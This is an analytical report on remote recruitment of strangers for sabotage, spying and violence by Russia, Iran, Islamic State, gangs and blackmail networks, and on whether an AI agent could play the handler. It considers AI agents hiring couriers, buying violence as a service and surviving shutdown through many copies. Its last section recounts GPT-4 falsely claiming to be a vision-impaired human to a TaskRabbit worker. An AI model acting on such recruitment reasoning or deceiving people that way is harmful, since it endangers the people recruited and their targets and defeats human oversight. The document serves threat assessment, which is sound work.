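In October 2025, a month after Lithuania announced its charges, Poland and Romania said they had stopped a Russian plot to send self-igniting parcels through the Ukrainian courier company Nova Poshta. The Moscow Times reports that one was allegedly meant to go off at logistics facilities in Bucharest. If the two governments are right, the arrests after the 2024 fires removed some couriers and intermediaries but did not cut off the organisers' supply of devices. This is plausible because the organisers could most easily replace the people who were easiest to arrest.

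The attempted attack on Leipzig airport in August 2026 only partly fits the pattern of the earlier cases. On the evening of 4 August, a drone carrying explosives was found near a Ukrainian cargo plane, which had ammunition on board according to The Irish Times' *Leipzig drone bomb was found near Ukrainian plane carrying ammunition* (2026). A damaged detonator had kept it from exploding. On 1 September the German government blamed Russia. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said that the device showed great technical expertise and contained components familiar from other Russian operations, but that "low-level" agents appeared to have carried out the plan, as ABC News' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026) reports. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the incident a provocation.

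DNA may directly link the Leipzig drone to the parcels. Euronews' *След ДНК связал начинённый взрывчаткой дрон в Лейпциге с делом о взрывах* (2026) cites media reports that DNA on the drone matched a trace from the 2024 parcel investigation. According to The Insider's *German investigators identify Russian and Belarusian suspects in Leipzig airport drone attack* (2026), police found one suspect's DNA inside a tin that held explosives and on an antenna in a tree near the airport, and the samples matched others from Lithuania and Finland. Investigators think a second man was the coordinator and instructor. He flew into Berlin in late July, drove towards Leipzig and left Germany two days before the attack.

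In the Leipzig case, the man who put his hand into a tin of explosives probably knew what he was carrying, and an instructor came in person rather than directing the work remotely. The case is good evidence that Russia supplies expertly made weapons to people it is willing to acknowledge or disown as convenient, but it doesn't show that a stranger can get such an attack done by text.

### Bomb carriers in Ukraine

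In Ukraine, recruits have carried explosives themselves. *Easy money from the enemy*, Frontliner's guide warning Ukrainians about recruiters, lists the usual first requests: photographing a building, sharing coordinates or leaving a package. Later tasks include arson and planting explosives. A request to leave a package can therefore be a harmless first test or the attack itself, and the recruit can't tell which from the wording.

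Recruiters there rarely admit to working for Russia. Frontliner describes them posing as entrepreneurs or members of Ukraine's security services. According to *What's behind the rise of teens spying for Russia?*, a blog post by a designer of location-based games, some tell a recruit that the target is a bad man who owes them money. If the recruit wants to stop, recruiters may threaten to report his earlier tasks to the police.

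Many recruits are very young. The blog post reports that almost a quarter of the 800 people Ukraine accused of sabotage and terrorism in 2025 were under 18. In 2024 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, found two groups of fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds in Kharkiv photographing the city's air defences for what their handler called a scavenger hunt. The groups did not know about each other. Russia used the pictures for air strikes. The handler had also told the teenagers to burn military vehicles and railway transformers, and the blogger reasonably doubts that all of them still thought it was a game.

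Ukraine has arrested some teenagers for building bombs, according to the blog post, but most recruits of that age never reach that stage. By then they probably suspect what is going on and are trying to get out, and handlers use blackmail and threats to keep them. The SBU now runs hundreds of school classes on how to recognise a recruiter.

A recruit who plants explosives also risks his own life, and he may not have agreed to that. Organisations that use suicide bombers have to find people willing to die and keep them willing until the last moment. A handler who could trigger a bomb from another country would need only somebody willing to carry a bag to an address. The recruit might even know that the bag held a bomb and still expect to walk away, as long as the handler hid from him when it would explode.

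### What ignorance buys the handler, and what it costs

First, a handler who conceals the purpose has less persuading to do. Jencius accepted €500 and a taxi, and presumably would have wanted more, or refused, if he had known he was helping to set fire to a cargo plane. The handler can also recruit from everyone willing to smuggle cigarettes or drugs, a much larger group than those willing to commit terrorism.

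A recruit who does not know what he is part of also has little to tell investigators. Jencius says he told them all he knew, and he could describe Tomas and the places where he had left things. But the prosecutor told BNS that investigators never established why he was given SIM cards to carry from country to country, although he had done it several times. Earl, by contrast, knew what he was doing and whom he had asked to do it, so his phone led police to the plot against Chichvarkin and to Reeves and Mensah.

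However, a recruit who doesn't know the purpose of his task can't correct his own mistakes. Jencius failed to find the correct grave on two trips. A man who knew what the cards were for might have picked a sensible alternative, but Jencius couldn't judge which changes mattered, so somebody had to be on hand to direct him by phone. Knowing the purpose causes other errors, as when Earl burned the warehouse before his handler had approved it. A handler who wants exact obedience may still prefer a courier who has to ask for instructions.

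The disguise also has to survive inspection. Jencius looked inside his bag because Tomas had told him to clean and photograph the contents. He saw creams and sex toys, which satisfied him, and the finished parcels got past DHL's X-ray machines. A bag with a bomb in it is harder to explain to a carrier who opens it. He has more reason to go to the police than a recruit who understood the job and took the money, because he has just learned that his employer may have been about to kill him. Ukraine has made reporting easy with a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB agent", after the Russian security service that recruits there. According to the blog post, it received 17,000 tips in fifteen months.

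The main drawback of keeping a courier ignorant falls on the sponsor, who still needs someone else with the knowledge and skill to build the device, choose the disguise and leave the bag where the courier will find it. The organisers of the parcel plot could use people as unprepared as Jencius because others in the network were well prepared. An AI agent without such people could hire plenty of couriers but would have nothing dangerous to give them unless it found another source of materials.

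Accepting a recruit's death, unlike obtaining materials, takes no resources. A handler in Russia could let a recruit die and advertise for another the next day. Consequences such as a murder investigation would fall mostly on recruits and intermediaries inside Ukraine. A handler whom investigators could reach, or whose accounts and servers they could shut down, would take a far greater risk with each death, however little he cared about the recruit.

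## Iran's recruitment of Israelis through Telegram

Iran's handlers have a harder task than Russia's recruiters in Europe, who can look for people with no strong feelings about the war in Ukraine. The Israelis they write to live in a country at war with Iran, and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, searches for anyone who answers. The handlers try to compensate by writing to a great many people. Their results give some idea of how well mass messaging works when the public is hostile and the police are capable.

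### Two years of arrests

The Shin Bet exposed 13 serious espionage cases in 2024, and prosecutors indicted 27 Israelis, according to Iran International. For 2025, the service reported 25 people indicted and 120 incidents thwarted, according to The Jerusalem Post. In the two years to October 2026, the authorities arrested nearly 100 Israelis, but courts tried only eight, according to Lior Shalev (2026) of the Israeli news site mako. Those arrested included a 72-year-old man and a 13-year-old boy whose handler had wanted a picture of an air-defence battery.

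On 6 December 2026 the Shin Bet and police announced six more arrests, all of people in their twenties, including one soldier. Israel National News' *Telegram "agents" group exposed* (2026) reports that five had allegedly photographed places in Eilat, Ashdod and Netanya in exchange for cryptocurrency, and that some talked to their handlers in a Telegram group called "The Agents". Maya Cohen (2026) reported on the Hebrew news site ynet that prosecutors charged five of the six the same day.

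Some published figures are hard to reconcile. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post reports more than 35 indictments for 2025 alone, but Ynetnews' *Dozens of Israelis accused of spying for Iran, but only one jailed* reports 35 indictments, against 54 people, since the start of the war. The Shin Bet's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to 52 people, so the 35 indictments probably cover both years. In February 2026 police counted about 40 indictments and some 70 people since October 2023, according to The Jerusalem Post. Shalev also reports 197 indictments, but that figure covers every kind of service to an enemy, not only work for Iran.

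The Shin Bet also said that Iranian plots to use Israelis as spies rose by 400% in 2025, after a similar rise in 2024. Two such increases would mean 25 times as many plots in 2025 as in 2023, yet slightly fewer people faced charges in 2025 than in 2024. Either the extra attempts produced few extra spies, or the two percentages measure different things, since Iran International applies the 2024 figure to people detained.

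### Elimelech Stern and the road-safety posters

Elimelech Stern, a 22-year-old religious scribe from Beit Shemesh, owed about $19,000 and had bought a smartphone to trade cryptocurrency. Ynetnews' *Case uncovered* reconstructs his recruitment from his Shin Bet interrogations. In March 2024, a Telegram user called Anna Elena offered him tasks paying between $100 and $100,000. She said she was bringing a road-safety campaign from England to Israel and needed people to hang posters. Stern, who had already lost money to an online scam, searched Google to check whether hanging posters was illegal.

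The sums below are the ones Stern gave his interrogators, except for the price of burning cars, which comes from i24NEWS's *Iranian spy*.

| Task | Offer | What Stern did |
|---|---|---|
| Print 150 posters of a bloodied hand | $20 for each poster he later hung | Sent a photograph of the stack and received $50 |
| Hang them in Tel Aviv | $2,600 | Hired a man who hung about 130, and received $1,500 |
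| Burn a forest near Jerusalem | $3,000, then $7,000 | Refused |
| Burn or vandalise cars at protests | Up to $3,000 a car | Refused |
| Shoot someone | $75,000 and a flight abroad | Refused |

Stern thought an ultra-Orthodox man hanging posters in Tel Aviv would attract attention, so he advertised the job in a Telegram group. A man named Jonathan answered within minutes. Anna Elena later asked for Jonathan's profile, but Stern withheld it because he was afraid of losing his cut. When Stern told Jonathan about the requests for arson, Jonathan urged him to carry on. Stern told the Shin Bet that he would have stopped without this encouragement, though as a suspect he had reason to say so. If his account is true, a local man who shared the income kept him working when Anna Elena's messages alone might not have.

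He refused to commit violence even for more money, turning down the forest fire at both prices and a shooting for about four times his debts. He stayed in contact because he wanted to keep earning money from the posters. He also accepted tasks that were meant to frighten people. Anna Elena asked him to leave a sheep's head at the home of Israel's ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He couldn't get one, i24NEWS reports, so the task was changed to leaving a headless doll with a knife and flowers, and he sent her photographs of the flowers for approval.

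The Jerusalem District Court sentenced Stern to three years in prison in February 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post, the court found that he had been willing to perform some of the more serious tasks and had dropped them only because he could not carry them out. This seems to conflict with reports by Israel Hayom (2024) and i24NEWS that he refused to commit arson and murder, but the finding may refer to other tasks, such as the one involving the sheep's head.

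Ynetnews does not say how the Shin Bet found him, but he had not been discreet. When Anna Elena sent him to collect a buried phone, he worried that it might be a bomb. He asked a stranger who ran a Telegram channel with more than 100,000 followers about it, and also asked him for a police officer's number.

### Alexander Granovsky and nine burned vehicles

Alexander Granovsky, from Petah Tikva, went further than Stern within three weeks. He began communicating with an Iranian handler in late November 2024, and police arrested him on 15 December. He started with graffiti against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, for which he received hundreds of shekels, according to *Cash for chaos* (Cohen and Cohen, 2026). He then burned nine vehicles and received €900 in cryptocurrency for some of them.

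The handler also told Granovsky to buy a handgun. Granovsky answered that he would not kill or wound anyone but might be willing to shoot at houses.

Granovsky was unreliable. When his handler sent him to photograph a power station in Hadera, he said the security was too heavy, asked for more money and left when he didn't get it. He bought an army uniform as instructed, then said someone had stolen it. He agreed to make Molotov cocktails but said he couldn't follow the instructional video because it was in Ukrainian. These excuses may all have been true, but his handler probably had no better way to check them than Earl's Wagner handler had to check Earl's boasts.

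In September 2026 a court sentenced Granovsky to thirteen and a half years in prison. Prosecutors called it the harshest sentence so far in these cases, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Petah Tikva man sentenced to 13.5 years for aiding Iranian agent*. His lawyers cited drug addiction and mental health difficulties.

Stern refused to light one fire for $7,000, while Granovsky lit several for €900. The person seems to have mattered much more than the price. This gives an advantage to a handler who writes to many people, because he can keep asking until he finds someone who will burn a car. Asking many people helped less with murder, which both men refused.

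### A plan to kill a nuclear scientist

Prosecutors say one group did receive an order to kill. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian assassination plot on Israeli nuclear scientist ends in convictions* describes the amended indictment. In September 2024, somebody acting for Iran contacted Rami Alyan, a resident of Beit Safafa in Jerusalem, and offered to pay him for assignments. His associates sprayed slogans in the city and photographed them. The contact then allegedly told Alyan to form a cell and kill a nuclear scientist and his family.

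The group drove to the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, where security staff refused to let them in. Two members of the group filmed the entrance, and they all went home. One passenger, Omri Abu Hamida, learned on the way that the trip was for the Iranian contact. Back in Jerusalem, he asked why the Iranians wanted film of a gate and was told that they wanted to kill someone there. According to the indictment, he did nothing to prevent it.

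The same group also faked attacks for video. One man admitted arranging for someone to throw a stun grenade at an empty house in Katanna, and filming it so that it would look like an attack on a Jewish home. Another helped obtain a fake police number plate for a video that would appear to show an attack on a patrol car. The group may have been more interested in being paid for violence than in committing it. Paying for videos gives recruits a reason to fake them, so a handler needs another source of information to know whether anybody was hurt.

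*Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) reports that police arrested seven people in October 2024 and that a mayor was also a target. Neither account gives a price for the killing or explains how investigators found the group. Four of the seven pleaded guilty to lesser offences in September 2026. Alyan and two others are still on trial, and the courts have convicted nobody of planning the murder.

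Other cases also involved talk of killing but no death. Vladislav Victorsson, whom prosecutors accuse of burning cars for Iran, allegedly agreed to consider an assassination. Moti Maman, the 72-year-old, allegedly entered Iran twice and discussed attacks with his recruiters in person rather than by text. He told interrogators he didn't know what he would have done if the recruiters had brought him a million dollars, and he was sentenced to ten years in prison.

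### How many approaches each recruit costs

Chief Inspector Meir Goren, of the police's national crime unit, told Ynetnews that Iranian handlers send hundreds of messages until someone responds. A commentator named Ailam told Iran International that thousands of Israelis were receiving approaches, and that Tehran would consider it worthwhile if even one percent of a thousand messages succeeded. The one percent figure was his illustration, not a measured rate.

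There is no reliable denominator for a recruitment rate because the Shin Bet counts plots, incidents and indictments rather than messages sent or people contacted. Dividing the hundred or so people arrested by "thousands" would give a few percent at most, but would leave out every recruit the Shin Bet missed and anyone who took a first payment and disappeared.

Assassinations by recruits are easier to count than their lesser tasks, because the Shin Bet could miss a man photographing a port but not the murder of a minister. Crissy's earlier overview, *Spies among us*, describes the assassination plots as failed, and none of the later cases described here ended in a killing.

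Finding no one among a hundred recruits who went through with a killing doesn't prove that such recruits don't exist. If one recruit in fifty would have done so, there would still be about a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) of seeing none in a hundred. The real chance would be higher, because handlers asked only some of these people to kill, and police stopped some of them within weeks. So a sponsor that sent a hundred times as many messages, as an AI agent might, could perhaps find a killer, but it would also contact a hundred times as many people who might call the police.

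### Did the recruits know they were working for Iran?

Sources disagree about whether the Israelis recruited by Iran knew whom they were obeying. Iran's campaign is a stricter test of obedience than Russia's only if they did. Goren claimed that 99 percent of suspects know they are dealing with an Iranian entity. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis were recruited via Telegram to spy for Iran*, summarising reporting by Haaretz, says that most of those detained were "clueless" and thought they were answering real job offers. One young man was told to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it.

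The cases that went beyond errands fit Goren's view better, though his 99 percent is surely rhetorical and a police officer has reason to stress guilt. Granovsky sprayed "Children of Ruhollah", an apparent reference to Ayatollah Khomeini, on some of the vehicles he burned. According to Ynetnews, prosecutors say that two boys aged 14 and 16 photographed shopping centres and carried on after learning of their handler's connection to Tehran. The court in Stern's case found that he at least suspected a foreign state was involved and "preferred to turn a blind eye".

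The people around the recruits often kept quiet too. In the December 2026 case, Israel National News reports that relatives and other citizens knew about the contact with Iran. Public hostility to Iran therefore protected Israel less than one might expect. Some Israelis will do small jobs for an enemy during a war, so an AI agent that admitted to being an AI would probably be able to recruit some people too. However, people may object to taking orders from a machine for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

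### Whether the handlers used AI

It is unclear whether Iranian handlers use AI to find Israelis, invent personas or translate messages. Haaretz found that they communicated in Hebrew, which they could have done with an AI model, an older translation program or a Hebrew-speaking colleague.

Two details from 2024 are slight evidence against AI involvement. Anna Elena's first message to Stern was in English, which he couldn't read without translating it, and Granovsky's handler sent him a video in a language he didn't speak. A current AI model could easily have avoided both mistakes. Anna Elena did keep up her story of living in Canada. When Stern tested her by asking the time, she gave an answer that matched Toronto, though a careful person with a clock could have done the same.

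The published accounts of Stern's interrogations don't mention AI. This is weak evidence that the handlers didn't use it, because a prosecutor can convict the recipient of a message without knowing how the sender composed it. Handlers may also have changed their methods since 2024. For now, the Israeli cases are evidence of what fairly clumsy messages can achieve, and it would be a mistake to count them as AI recruitment.

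### What Iran gained

When Stern asked whether he should attack the cars of left-wing or right-wing protesters, Anna Elena replied that it didn't matter because the main goal was "to sow chaos in the country". By that standard, Iran had some success for very little money, getting burned cars, political graffiti and two years of news about Israeli spies. The prison service opened a special wing for the suspects, which has since closed, and the Shin Bet now runs a campaign to warn ultra-Orthodox communities about recruiters.

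The value of the intelligence is harder to assess. Granovsky's pictures of a Tel Aviv power station showed its chimneys from a distance. None of the recruits in the Haaretz report had access to classified information, whereas before the war Iran had recruited Gonen Segev, a former energy minister. Some later recruits had better access to sensitive information. In July 2026 prosecutors charged a man who had served in a classified army unit, and an ambulance driver accused of sending Iran details of hospitals' emergency preparations.

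The campaign would so far count as a failure for a sponsor that needed the serious tasks done. Iran wanted particular people killed, but its recruits refused, stalled, staged a film or encountered a guard at the gate. These tasks also bring untrained people to the places Israel watches most closely. Fares Abu al-Hija, whose Telegram handler called himself Martin, hid phones and took photographs before he travelled to the home of the former defence minister Yoav Gallant, where police arrested him.

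### Which of the five conditions mattered

Iran's willingness to lose recruits mattered most. Sending hundreds of messages to find one person, then losing that person within weeks, only makes sense for a sponsor that can keep finding replacements. Iran was still recruiting after nearly a hundred arrests.

It could do so because of its safe haven. Stern gave police his phone when they arrested him, but the messages on it did not lead to Anna Elena's arrest. The haven still worked for recruitment even during open war, since Shalev reports that waves of arrests came around Israel's military operations against Iran.

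Money mattered less. Iran offered large sums for murder, but the known payments to recruits were small, and the larger offers did not persuade recruits to carry out the more serious acts. The handlers also showed little knowledge of targets. Granovsky's handler asked him for the addresses of generals and ministers, but he knew only which neighbourhood the former army chief Benny Gantz lived in.

Iran supplied few materials, and its recruits seem to have done much of the delivery. One of Stern's helpers dug up the phone from Anna Elena, which somebody else must have buried. The other hid cash in 25 places in Tel Aviv and Jerusalem, presumably for other people to collect. This arrangement was simpler than the parcel network in Lithuania, which had to move working incendiary devices. An AI agent with money and a few obedient couriers could probably arrange it too, but without a haven like Iran's,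 it could not count on being able to continue after they were arrested.

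## Remote handlers with no state behind them

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, took up remote handling for much the same reason that Russia later did. It preferred to train foreigners in Syria and send them home to attack. According to *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018), the United States and its allies made that harder through military pressure, intelligence work and tighter security on the Turkish border. The group came to rely on "virtual planners", who used encrypted apps to find supporters in the target country, pick a target and give technical advice. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman (2017) write in *ISIL’s Virtual Planners* that most of these supporters had never met their planner.

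Islamic State's planners had no government behind them, but they are an imperfect test of whether a handler needs a state, because the group had territory, an income and a division for foreign attacks, with regional commands that matched planners to recruits by language. Gangs, blackmailers and telephone fraudsters are a better test because they had fewer resources.

### How many plots the planners directed

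Several studies have counted these plots. *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal, 2016) covers European plots linked to Islamic State, while *European Islamist Plots and Attacks Since 2014* (Simcox, 2017) covers every reported Islamist plot in Europe. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State’s Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) covers American cases. *Islamic State-Khorasan Province’s Virtual Planning* (Dass, 2024) covers only plots that the group directed remotely.

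| Study | Plots counted | Plots with remote contact |
|---|---|---|
| Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal | 38 in Europe, January 2014 to October 2016 | 19 with online instruction |
| Simcox | 142 in Europe, January 2014 to May 2017 | 27 in which contact with a foreign group was only electronic |
| Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens | 38 in the United States, March 2014 to March 2017 | At least 8 |
| Dass | 57 directed remotely, 2014 to 2020 | All 57, of which 89% failed |

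Dass gives 16 rather than 19 for the first European count, probably because three of the nineteen also involved people who had fought abroad.

Only about six of the 57 plots succeeded, a failure rate of 89%, and most of those used knives or vehicles. Plots by people with training or combat experience abroad did not succeed much more often. Simcox found that five of 30 (17%) caused casualties, and with numbers this small the difference could be chance. But those five attacks killed 178 people, more than half of all those killed by Islamist attackers in Europe in the period.

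Plots in which nobody had trained abroad caused casualties in roughly three cases out of ten. Some of the plotters had no contact with a foreign group, so a planner's help may have made an attack less likely to succeed. Dass suggests that the failure rate was high because security services can intercept online communications and the recruits lacked experience. But the comparison probably overstates the success rate of people who act alone, because it leaves out plots that one person considered and then dropped.

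It is also unclear how much the planners directed. In May 2015 two men with assault rifles attacked an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Garland, Texas, and police shot both dead before they could get in. The FBI director said one of them had exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas that day. The FBI could not read the messages, which might have been detailed orders or only encouragement. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens point out that this kind of contact let Islamic State claim attacks it had little to do with.

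### Undercover officers in the chat

The eight American plots in the table include the case of Jalil Aziz, who mainly put would-be fighters in touch with planners. In five of the other seven, an FBI informant or undercover agent was also in contact with the plotters.

Emanuel Lutchman, of Rochester, New York, wanted to join Islamic State in Libya. He found contact details for a planner, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, in one of the group's documents online. Al-Sudani told him to prove himself first with an attack on New Year's Eve 2015. Lutchman gathered three accomplices, all working for the FBI, who lent him $40 for a machete and other supplies because he had no money.

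Al-Sudani did little better with Mohamed Jalloh, a former National Guard soldier in Virginia. He had $700 sent to Jalloh through a relative in Sierra Leone and introduced him to a contact in the United States with whom he could plan an attack, but the contact was an FBI informant.

The FBI sought these encounters deliberately. The Intercept's *Undercover FBI Agents Swarm the Internet Seeking Contact With Terrorists* (2017) describes secret guidelines that let agents chat with people who are not under investigation. The bureau measured its online work by hours spent, messages posted and personas created, and so many agents were doing it that the bureau sometimes ended up investigating its own people. A handler looking for strangers has to make first contact somewhere they can find him, and police can go there too. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the conversation that follows, but it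 doesn't help if the other person is an officer.

Some people also said no. In 2014 Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker in Raqqa, and his colleague Reyaad Khan asked Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton of Minnesota to carry out an attack. He refused, and a court later convicted him of lying about his contact with them.

### Belief instead of pay

Apart from Jalloh's $700, money hardly features in the American cases. The recruits already believed in the cause and often made the first approach. Munir Abdulkader, in Ohio, had been praising Islamic State on Twitter for months before he contacted Hussain in the spring of 2015. Hussain persuaded him to carry out an attack at home instead of travelling to Syria. He gave Abdulkader the name and address of a soldier to kidnap and kill, but left him to find his own weapon. Abdulkader bought a rifle in an FBI sting.

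The same was true in France, where Rachid Kassim ran plots from Syria over Telegram. Simcox links him to nine of the twelve French plots in 2016 that involved teenagers, and says he steered untrained recruits towards weapons they could easily get. An all-female cell he guided tried and failed to blow up gas cylinders near Notre-Dame. According to *2016 French Female Attack Cell*, Kassim then used the women's dedication to shame men into further attacks.

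The group seldom supplied materials. Planners got recruits in India two rusty pistols and the ingredients for a bomb, but the bullets were unusable and the recruits could not make the explosive. In 2017 the group posted a partly built bomb to the Khayat brothers in Sydney, which *Operation Silves* describes as unseen in earlier remotely guided plots. The Khayats had a family connection to the group through another brother, who had become an Islamic State commander in Syria. They abandoned the attempt to get the bomb onto an airliner, and Australian police arrested them after a foreign intelligence tip.

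Islamic State's haven did not last. Targeted strikes killed Hussain and Khan in 2015, al-Sudani in 2016 and Kassim in February 2017. Dass finds that remotely planned plots fell sharply after 2016 and attributes this to the loss of the planners and of the group's territory. These losses came too close together for their effects to be separated. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens had expected planners outside the territory to be easier to intercept and also less credible, because living inside it had made Hussain look like a real member of the group.

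The group's Afghan branch, Islamic State-Khorasan, has since plotted attacks abroad without territory of that kind. Four Tajik men killed more than 130 people at the Crocus City Hall near Moscow in March 2024. One of them said in an interrogation video that an online preacher had recruited him over Telegram and offered him money. Statements made in Russian custody may be unreliable, but if this one is true, the attack is by far the deadliest that a remote handler has initiated. The plot involved more than messages, since Dass reports that the attackers had links to a network in Dagestan, in southern Russia, where security services found explosives and other weapons.

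### Violence for hire

Gangs that order shootings and bombings over social media do so for profit and pay young people to carry them out. The practice began in Sweden and spread across Europe, according to TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*. The Norwegian police statement *Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (2025) says that recruits want status or a sense of belonging as well as money, and that gangs deliberately use young perpetrators to lower their own risk.

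In April 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, set up a task force called GRIMM to deal with the trade. Sweden leads it, as Cornelia Riehle (2025) reports in *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service*. It had eleven member countries by the following spring, including Britain, Norway and Iceland.

Europol's task force made 193 arrests in its first six months. Police classed 63 people as perpetrators, 40 as enablers, 84 as recruiters and six as instigators. After a year the total was 280, according to Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026). Euronews reports that the task force had also identified more than 1,400 people linked to violence for hire, so it had arrested at most about one in five of them.

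Nearly half of the first 193 people the task force arrested were recruiters or instigators. In the Russian and Iranian cases, police caught dozens of recruits but hardly ever a handler. Part of the difference is that the task force goes after organisers, while local police may arrest many of the teenagers without its involvement. But the task force could not have arrested 84 recruiters if they had all been in Russia or Iran.

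Gang leaders try to find havens abroad. The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* reports that one German on the list is suspected of directing killings in Germany from another country. In August and September 2026, police in Spain, Morocco and France arrested five alleged organisers and recruiters, including a 21-year-old Swede in the Spanish resort of Sitges and a man in his twenties in Paris whom police suspect of preparing a murder. Albanian Daily News' *Ordering Violence from Abroad* (2026) describes several suspects who operated outside the countries where the crimes took place. Moving abroad can delay arrest, but a foreign government has no reason to protect a gang leader unless he is useful to it.

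Some of the gangs may be working for states. ICCT suggests that Russia has relatively few known operations in Scandinavia because it subcontracted some to Iran, which could use a Swedish criminal network called Foxtrot. Where this hypothesis holds, the gangs are a poor example of handlers without a state. Most of the gangs' hiring can be explained without a state, since they have rivals to kill and earnings to pay for it. The German suspect is also wanted for drug trafficking and money laundering.

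Besides messages and money, the gangs supply recruits with weapons and training in killing, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026). Someone therefore has to get a gun to a teenager in the right city. An AI agent would have no such people of its own, but it might not need them, because with enough money it could buy violence as a service. It would then depend on criminals who could cheat it and whom Europol is trying to arrest.

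### Blackmail and deception

The online network 764 coerces children without using money or weapons. Bradley Cadenhead, a teenager in Texas, started it in 2021 and named it after the first digits of his postcode. Its members win a child's trust, obtain something the child wants kept secret, and use it to force the child to self-harm or hurt others. In 2025 the FBI said it had more than 250 investigations connected with the network, across all 55 of its field offices. It has warned that victims of such groups are typically between 10 and 17 years old.

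764 belongs to a wider online scene known as the Com. *Europol Arrests Over 190 People, Disrupts Violence-as-a-Service Criminal Networks* (Apostol, 2025) mentions an FBI warning about another part of the Com, IRL ("in real life") Com. Some IRL Com groups take paid commissions for violence, so blackmailers are not always clearly distinct from groups that offer violence for hire.

Distance does not seem to weaken this kind of control. Prosecutors in Hamburg charged a young man with murder over the suicide of a 13-year-old in the United States whom he knew only online. But the victims are isolated children, and most of the harm is to the children themselves. Someone who can terrify a 13-year-old might be unable to control an adult like Jake Reeves, who wanted his £8,000.

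In the summer of 2023 and again in December 2024, telephone fraudsters got adults across Russia, many of them pensioners, to attack enlistment offices, banks, post offices and police cars. The callers posed as security officers or bank staff. In many cases they had already taken the victim's savings, and they presented setting fires as a way to catch the thieves or get the money back. Pensioners who would never have sold their services to a foreign power set fire to public buildings because they believed they were helping the authorities.

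Russian officials say the callers work from Ukraine and blame its security services. If they are right, some of these handlers did have a state behind them, which is plausible given Yaffa's reporting that Ukraine uses unsuspecting people inside Russia. But ordinary fraudsters would have been just as safe there, because Russian police cannot arrest anyone in Kyiv during the war. A conflict between two countries can therefore protect a handler even if neither country means to.

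### How much of a state's help was replaceable

| Handlers | What they lacked | What took its place |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State's planners | Most of the money and materials, and a lasting haven | Belief, and the planner's standing among believers |
| Violence-for-hire gangs | State funds and a reliable haven | Criminal earnings, and moving abroad |
| 764 | Money, materials and a haven | Blackmail |
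| Telephone fraudsters | Pay for recruits, and materials | Deception |

Someone who thinks remote handling needs a state could reply that these handlers still had advantages an AI would lack, such as personal standing, local contacts or a cause they shared with the recruit.

A handler's standing with recruits mattered in Islamic State's remote recruitment. Munther Saleh, in New York, asked Hussain whether a friend's planned suicide attack was religiously permissible, and Hussain told him it was. Yeo (2026), in *When AI Agents Recruit*, describes how the Malaysian fighter Muhammad Wanndy built a following from Syria on his personal appeal and supposed religious authority. Building that following took a great deal of work. Yeo thinks AI could reduce such work, but he finds no evidence so far that anyone has organised chatbots to radicalise people.

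But undercover work suggests that standing and shared belief can be faked. Justin Sullivan, a teenager in North Carolina, discussed his plans for a mass shooting with an FBI employee who posed as a fellow supporter, and the two apparently never met. Al-Sudani trusted an informant enough to send Jalloh to him. ICCT reports that Russian handlers have also faked a shared cause. After a recruit failed to burn down a house, they offered a bounty for burning it down in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there. An AI could appeal to a cause in the same way without holding any beliefs. Sullivan already wanted to kill people, though, so the FBI employee only had to avoid putting him off, and the case doesn't show that a handler could persuade someone who had no such wish.

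Local contacts are harder to fake. In every case where remote handlers without a recognised state obtained guns or explosives and used them to kill several people, others nearby seem to have helped. The Crocus attackers had links to the network in Dagestan, and the gangs have people who can deliver weapons. The fraudsters and 764 had no such help, and their victims did only what one frightened or deceived person can do alone.

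People with no state behind them can also get strangers to do serious harm from a distance. A teenager in Texas did it through blackmail, and fraudsters did it by telephone. The objection that this takes a state is therefore weak for a single crude act such as a fire. It is much stronger for an operation like the Vilnius parcels, which needed hidden devices, several couriers and a coordinator. Gangs can manage part of that, but they have spent years building up people and money, and an AI agent starting from nothing would have neither.

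Because no state sheltered them, most of these handlers lost their freedom or their lives, often within a year or two of becoming known. That was long enough to do harm, and their removal did not always end what they had started. Cadenhead was in custody within months of founding 764, and a court sentenced him to 80 years in 2023, but the network kept growing because other people copied what he did. When handlers can replace one another, each needs less protection. An AI system running in many copies might gain the same advantage, but if all the copies depended on one developer or hosting company, that company could shut them down together, which nobody could do to a scattered group of teenagers.

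## AI agents that hire and manage people

To replace the human handlers who wrote from Krasnodar, Raqqa and Iran, an AI agent would have to find someone, explain the job, check the result and pay, as any remote employer does. AI agents have been openly trying to hire and manage people since early 2026, mostly for errands and shop work, and they have been better at hiring than at managing.

### The TaskRabbit test of 2023

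The best-known case of an AI hiring a person is older, and the popular version of it is wrong. When OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a vision impairment that made the images hard to see.

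In the GPT-4 test, the researchers suggested hiring a worker and supplied the means to do it, although people often retell the story as if the AI had thought of hiring a human itself. GPT-4 wrote the messages, including the excuse. The test is therefore early evidence that an AI can write a recruiter's messages, but it doesn't show that a model would think of recruiting anyone or could have arranged it alone.

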